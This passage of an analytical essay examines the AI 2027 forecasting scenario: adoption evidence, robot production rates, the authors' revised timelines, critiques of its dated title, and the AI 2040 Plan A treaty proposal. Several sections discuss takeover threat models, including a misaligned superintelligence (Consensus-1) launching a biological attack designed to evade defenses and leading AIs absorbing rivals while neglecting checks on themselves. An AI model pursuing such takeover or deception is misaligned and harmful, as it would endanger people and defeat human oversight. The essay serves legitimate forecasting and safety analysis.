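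AI's effect on output supports the objection. Because most people used AI so little, it raised labor productivity by only an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. But that estimate is an average for the whole economy in 2024, so it doesn't measure the effect at the few firms that build the strongest models.

Programmers adopted AI earlier than most. The AI Futures Project cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 62% of them already used it to help write code and another 14% planned to soon. It also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. These figures fit the argument about bold adopters, and coding is the use that matters most to OpenBrain. But the figures don't measure how much more software programmers finish with AI.

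In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the gain from AI to be lost before it reaches a finished product, because AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation and other outside limits hold back the rest. Radiology is the best example for their side. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasts now show the profession growing for decades, apparently not because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill.

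The same kind of loss could weaken *AI 2027*'s research speedup, depending on its cause. A software company might use AI to write three times as much code but release only one and a half times as many products. If releases lag because people still have to test the code and decide what is worth building, OpenBrain would have the same problem. Weak demand for new apps, however, wouldn't affect OpenBrain's research code, which it writes for its own use.

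### A million robots a month

From 2028, the scenario in *AI 2027* depends on adoption in the physical world. In the race ending, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of that year, and the robot economy doubles in about a year. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that adoption faces more barriers in industry than in office work, especially when it requires building robots and refitting factories. It doesn't consider these barriers insurmountable, because superintelligence would help with both the engineering and the bureaucracy.

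A one-year doubling time could not bring production to a million robots a month on *AI 2027*'s schedule. The slower *Take-off* scenario reaches about 30,000 humanoid robots a month at the end of 2029, and growing from there to a million would take five doublings, or five years. *AI 2027* therefore has to rely on converting existing factories first.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander cites as a precedent Willow Run, the plant where Ford built bombers during the Second World War. About three years after the government asked for it, the plant was producing a bomber an hour. *AI 2027* allows one year from the arrival of superintelligence to the production of a million robots a month, and about six months from the opening of the special economic zones. Superintelligence would have to work three to six times as fast as Ford did with wartime government support.

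The amount of raw material needed is unlikely to prevent this. If a robot weighs 70 kilograms and a car 1.5 tonnes, twelve million robots a year weigh as much as 560,000 cars, and the world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year. Precision parts look harder to supply. A humanoid needs dozens of small motors and gears as well as sensors and batteries, and a converted car plant would still depend on other factories for most of them, so those factories would have to expand at the same time.

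The doubling time would also be hard to achieve. Suppose an economy owns buildings and machines worth three years of its output, very roughly as rich countries do now, and uses everything it produces to build more. Ignoring wear, it would double in about two years. To double in one year, it would need equipment that produces its own value in about seventeen months. That is conceivable, because robots can work around the clock and don't need houses or shops, which make up much of today's capital. But doubling in a year leaves almost no slack for a late shipment, a scarce mineral or a design that fails in use.

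Even a one-year doubling time seems too slow for the story's last chapter. If production started at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubled every year, it would add about 32 million robots by mid-2030, or roughly one for every 250 people. That is a small workforce for factories that fill the zones and cover large parts of the ocean by early 2030. For the story to work, either each robot must do the work of a great many people or the doubling time must fall well below a year.

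### If defenses improve as well

A slower buildup might not restore human control, but it would delay the killing and leave more time to prepare. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks *AI 2027* underrates such preparation. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defenses roughly where they are. Yet even in the race ending, the scenario's infographic includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029.

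He mainly disputes the biological attack of mid-2030. He suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, that instant tests telling people to isolate could cut it threefold, and that stronger immune defenses could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so the measures would bring that number to one or less and outbreaks would die out. Constant genetic sequencing of viruses in the environment could also expose a pathogen designed to spread quietly.

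The calculation depends heavily on the tests. If they missed an engineered pathogen, the remaining measures would reduce transmission only sixfold, and each person with a disease as contagious as measles would still infect two or three others. The attacker in *AI 2027* is a superintelligence that could design its weapons to evade the tests.

Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that is already in a powerful position, though he doesn't claim that people would win cleanly. Deterrence would require local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control to run physical security. Consensus-1 would also have to be unable either to disable all their defenses at once by hacking or to persuade people that defense is pointless.

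He is more optimistic than most experts about defending against hacking, because developers with strong AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He wants people to have loyal AIs on their own devices to protect them from persuasion.

Kokotajlo (2025), however, points out in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in the race ending works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He also expects the first superintelligences to use their lead to merge with rivals or drive them out of business. The remaining AIs could then run impressive defense projects while neglecting those that might stop the AIs themselves. Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be much messier than the single clean strike in his story.

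Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagreed about how large a lead the attacker would need. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, and said he would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years. If Consensus-1 has to wait more than two years for its factories, an aligned rival could use that time to catch up and install defenses. Davidson's point is persuasive if such a rival exists, but the race ending doesn't include one.

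Defenses also face slow adoption. Filters and sensors have to go into millions of buildings, whose owners face the same budgets, regulations and inertia that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, while a biological attack might need only a few laboratories. Buterin accepts that many of his measures would be unrealistic on a short schedule in today's world, but he argues that a world able to cover its fields with factories by 2030 could also fit lamps and filters in its buildings. Slow physical production would delay both the factories and the defenses, which helps people only if the AI needs the factories before it can attack.

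## How the authors have revised their schedule

In the nine months after *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI later by about two and a half years, and Lifland moved his by about three and a half. During 2026 they both moved their dates earlier. By November both expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, as it does in the story.

The table gives their median forecasts, except in the last row, which gives the year they think the milestone will probably arrive. The AI Futures Project has changed which milestones it forecasts, so only rows with the same milestone are comparable. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

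| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
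| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

These are all dates. The length of the takeoff is a separate forecast, which the project revised mainly in December 2025.

### Later dates during 2025

Lifland revised his forecast first, from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons in its history of the forecasts: corrections to the original simulation, which had pushed the median of its simpler version back by a year and a half, and evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools made some programmers slower. In August Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2028 to the end of 2029, and by November he was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Lifland moved his to 2035 that month, after seeing early results from a new model.

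These changes are small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, and Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Neither had changed his mind much about the order of events. In December 2025 Kokotajlo still expected "basically the same sequence of events described in AI 2027", perhaps taking a year or two longer and with a smaller lead for the top company.

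### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model replaced the separate simulations of timelines and takeoff with a single model in three stages.

The first stage of the new model ends with the automated coder (AC). It starts from METR's time horizons and each forecaster's guess about the horizon an AC would need. METR had extended the trend in those horizons based on dates alone. The new model also adjusts for changes in what drives progress, as the old one did more crudely. Slower growth in chips or staff slows the trend, and help from AI speeds it up.

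The second stage runs from the automated coder (AC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AIs' research taste already is, and how fast that taste improves. In the third stage, AIs do all the research. Some runs reach superintelligence within months, while in others progress stops accelerating and depends on getting more chips.

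With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder (SC) in December 2031. The old time-horizon method had put it in January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the last, or in September 2028 if doublings took equal time. The new forecast is therefore three to five years later. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
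|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power, which the old method ignored | 1 year |

The two-year item arose partly because the old method neglected diminishing returns to research. The method also attributed too large a speedup to the AIs that come before the superhuman coder. About half of that excess came from the bug the forecasters reported that month, and the rest came from an optimistic choice of curve.

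Only about seven months of the five-year delay came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. The delay is therefore stronger evidence of a weak original simulation than of disappointing AI progress in 2025.

The new model's forecasts still depended heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve, the main target of titotal's criticism. When Kokotajlo assumed that every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long, instead of each taking less time than the last, and kept his other settings, the forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With equal doublings at the faster recent pace of about four months, the forecast was 2030.

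Lifland moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the old simulation, choosing 2030 for the superhuman coder when the output was December 2028, and he now thought 2030 had been the better answer.

### A slower and less certain takeoff

The takeoff forecast also changed. In the original version, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. The new model includes a test of whether better research taste alone, without more chips or better coding, could keep the doublings getting shorter. With median settings it can't, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of runs, and in 17% of runs they shorten at least as fast as in the original.

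Most of this difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AIs acquire research taste. The AI Futures Project based the new estimate on how fast AIs had passed through the human range on other skills. This is better evidence than the earlier guesses, though skill at games or exams may be a poor guide to skill at choosing experiments.

The new model also accounts for growth in the supply of chips, so the takeoff rarely stalls for decades. It gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within one year, and 43% within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because AIs might also speed up chip production and the wider economy. He still considered a takeoff as short as the one in *AI 2027* a serious possibility, but thought a longer one more likely.

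In this model, a fast takeoff is more likely when the superhuman coder arrives early, because some of the same conditions produce both. Among runs in which it arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in the original forecast, about twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, because if coding were automated late, companies would have far more chips by then and the takeoff might be extremely fast.

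In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began accounting for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the project's forecasts, even as the forecast dates moved earlier.

### What newspapers called a delay

The new model led to headlines about a postponed apocalypse. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new medians. They also mistook the date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when it came from Lifland's settings. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project corrected the newspapers, made Kokotajlo's settings the default, and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

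The newspapers exaggerated a real change. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved by more than two years in nine months, which is a lot when the predicted event was originally only three years away.

### Grading the story's pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. Progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

A pace ratio is the time AI takes to reach some value in the story divided by the time it takes in reality. If *AI 2027* predicts a test score for six months after publication and AI reaches it after eight, the ratio is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. Dividing an interval in the story by the ratio gives the expected interval in reality. The superhuman coder arrives 23 months after April 2025 in the story, so at a ratio of 65% it would take 23 ÷ 0.65, or about 35 months.

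| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Months from April 2025 | Superhuman coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 70% | 33 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | 31 | October 2027 |
| 90% | 26 | May 2027 |
| 100% | 23 | March 2027 |

In April the AI Futures Project (2026) wrote that a steady pace of 65% would bring the automated coder in 2028. The automated coder is defined more loosely than the superhuman coder, so its date can't go directly into this table. In August the project put the pace at 70–90%.

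A single ratio hides large differences between the individual predictions. In the February grading, company revenue was at about 80% of the prediction, but the speedup that AI gave to research was at only 17%. Slow revenue growth would undermine the scenario much less than a weak research speedup, because all of its events in 2027 result from that speedup. The 17% figure is uncertain, though, because the predicted speedup was still small at that stage and a slight measurement error would change the ratio a great deal.

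Dividing by a constant ratio also assumes that real progress will keep falling behind the forecast at the same rate. That is reasonable for steady trends such as datacenter construction, but much less so for a process that speeds itself up. The ratio is even less useful for the takeoff. At 65%, the story's nine months from coder to superintelligence would become fourteen, but the 2025 measurements didn't test how fast AIs improve once they do the research themselves.

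Actual revenue has since moved ahead of AI 2027, in which the fictional company OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Five more months at that rate would add $27 billion to its revenue through July, so Anthropic's total for the year will probably exceed OpenBrain's unless sales fall.

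*AI 2027* also has coding agents transforming software work in 2026. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The actual research speedup was closer to the story's than it appeared from the February grade. The AI Futures Project later used an estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.2 times faster in May 2026. If half of progress comes from algorithms, that means algorithmic progress was 1.4 times faster, just under the 1.5 that OpenBrain has in early 2026.

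### Earlier dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters' dates for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

Time horizons had kept growing quickly on METR's revised tests and with several new models, so both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

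That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new doubling time. So about a third of his revision may have come from a judgment about one model, and most of the rest from measurements.

By August the project's members wanted to rely less on time horizons, because they disagreed about how long a horizon would be enough and METR could no longer measure the best models well. They turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In December, Kokotajlo had wished for a trend in coding uplift but lacked the data.

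The simple version of this method assumes that the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If the present uplift is *u*, the uplift at the automated coder is *U*, and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. These values give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which ends in May 2028. In the next table, only the present uplift changes.

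| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study from February | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | A survey of Anthropic staff from April | September 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The Anthropic figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. This disagreement moves the date by less than two years, while the shape of the time-horizon curve moves it by five. The date also depends on the doubling time, which Kokotajlo took partly from the subjective impressions of Lifland and Greenblatt.

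The project also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. The result was similar to the dates based on time horizons and uplift, which the project's members found somewhat encouraging. The three estimates aren't fully independent, because the same people chose the settings and fed all three measures into the same model of research.

The final forecasts remained very wide. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Their co-author Brendan Halstead had a median of January 2029. All three assumed companies would go as fast as they technically could.

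### Back to 2027

Less than three months later, METR's investigation of Anthropic overturned these forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. METR had measured progress at 1.9 times that rate and attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. In the August model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

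The whole team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These figures imply a short takeoff, with only months between automated research and AI that can do all white-collar work. The team tried several ways of estimating when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

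| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

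Most of these methods rely on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. The February date also depends on matching the model to November alone. When the team kept only runs that also matched May's slower progress, the model's dates moved later.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that the speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That lead is doubtful, since the same figures imply a progress multiplier close to OpenBrain's in October 2026. Either way, *AI 2027* no longer looks clearly too fast on the measure that had been furthest behind its schedule.

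The surprise is evidence against the forecasting model as well as evidence for earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion, and they published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. The largest revision since *AI 2027* relies heavily on METR's redacted report, which outsiders can't properly check. Naam's data from OpenAI support the opposite conclusion.

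In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought the forecasters should have moved months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster progress. He thought some people were now overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

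### False precision and the title

These revisions are relevant to a common complaint about *AI 2027*, that its month-by-month dates make readers more confident in the timeline than its writers were. The usual reply is that people can check a forecast only if it gives specific dates.

The reply works well for 2025 and 2026. A story that said only that AI would someday speed up research could not have scored 17% on that prediction, and its writers would have had less reason to find out why. The authors' medians are also public, so anyone can see how often they changed their minds.

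The need for claims that can be graded is a weaker defense of naming specific months in 2027, because the writers could have put a range beside each milestone's date and still had claims to grade. They published such ranges in the supplements, which presumably fewer people read. The story itself puts a superhuman coder in March and a superhuman researcher in August, with little sign that the interval between them could easily be a year.

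The title "AI 2027" is harder to defend because it gives a year without the odds. Both men's median forecasts were already later than 2027 at publication. The AI Futures Project added a paragraph to the foreword in January 2026, which was a sensible correction but came nine months late.

The latest forecasts return to 2027, but that doesn't settle the complaint about the title *AI 2027*. Even if a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives that year, the title gave many readers a wrong idea of what the team believed in April 2025. If none arrives, readers may also dismiss the argument for a fast takeoff, even though it doesn't depend on when the takeoff starts.

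### A plan to slow the schedule

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation to governments rather than a forecast. In the scenario it recommends, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the agreement has the two governments take joint control of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to datacenters that both can inspect. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. From the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use AIs at that level to work on alignment until around 2040.

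In *AI 2027*, the AIs go from that level of research skill to superintelligence in about four months. In *AI 2040*, a similar stage takes roughly five years, with governments setting the pace of the most dangerous step. The economy hardly slows. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that output grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33 and that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Countries limit growth to one doubling a year, which is about how fast the robot economy grows in *AI 2027*.

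The extra time reflects a less hopeful view of alignment. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers produce an aligned AI about three months after they start rebuilding. When Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why a month or two wouldn't be enough, he answered, "Most things take more than three months." He expected that researchers would have to stop at several points and perhaps start again, and he wasn't sure that even a decade would be enough.

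The plan also avoids going too slowly. Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that arms control treaties often collapse and that better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous AIs. A hidden project using the missing 1.5% of chips might also succeed after somewhat more than a decade.

If the delay failed, the later takeoff could be faster. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the agreement collapsed after some years, companies might resume racing with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The plan therefore requires countries to destroy the datacenters built under the agreement if it breaks down. That may be its least believable promise, since each government would have to destroy its newest machines just as it stopped trusting the other.

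Some readers doubted that a hidden project would need so long when open companies had been about a year from superintelligence. The shortage of chips explains much of the gap. With 1.5% as many chips, a year's work would take 67 years if progress depended on chips alone. But the plan also requires companies to publish their research, which would help anyone working in secret. Critics added that a much more efficient algorithm could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The plan would steer companies toward larger training runs to make such discoveries less likely, but publication would spread any that were made.

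A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the politics were the weak point of Plan A. The plan assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI mainly as a dangerous race with China. The reader expected a government that alarmed to take over the AI companies, which the scenario doesn't explore. The project gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen.

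The November forecast may leave too little time for the plan. Under it, an American president decides in 2028 or 2029 whether to seek an international agreement, and the inspection equipment takes one to two years to develop. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, companies could automate their research before the talks begin. Lifland and colleagues now want the whole industry to pause first and the agreement to come later.
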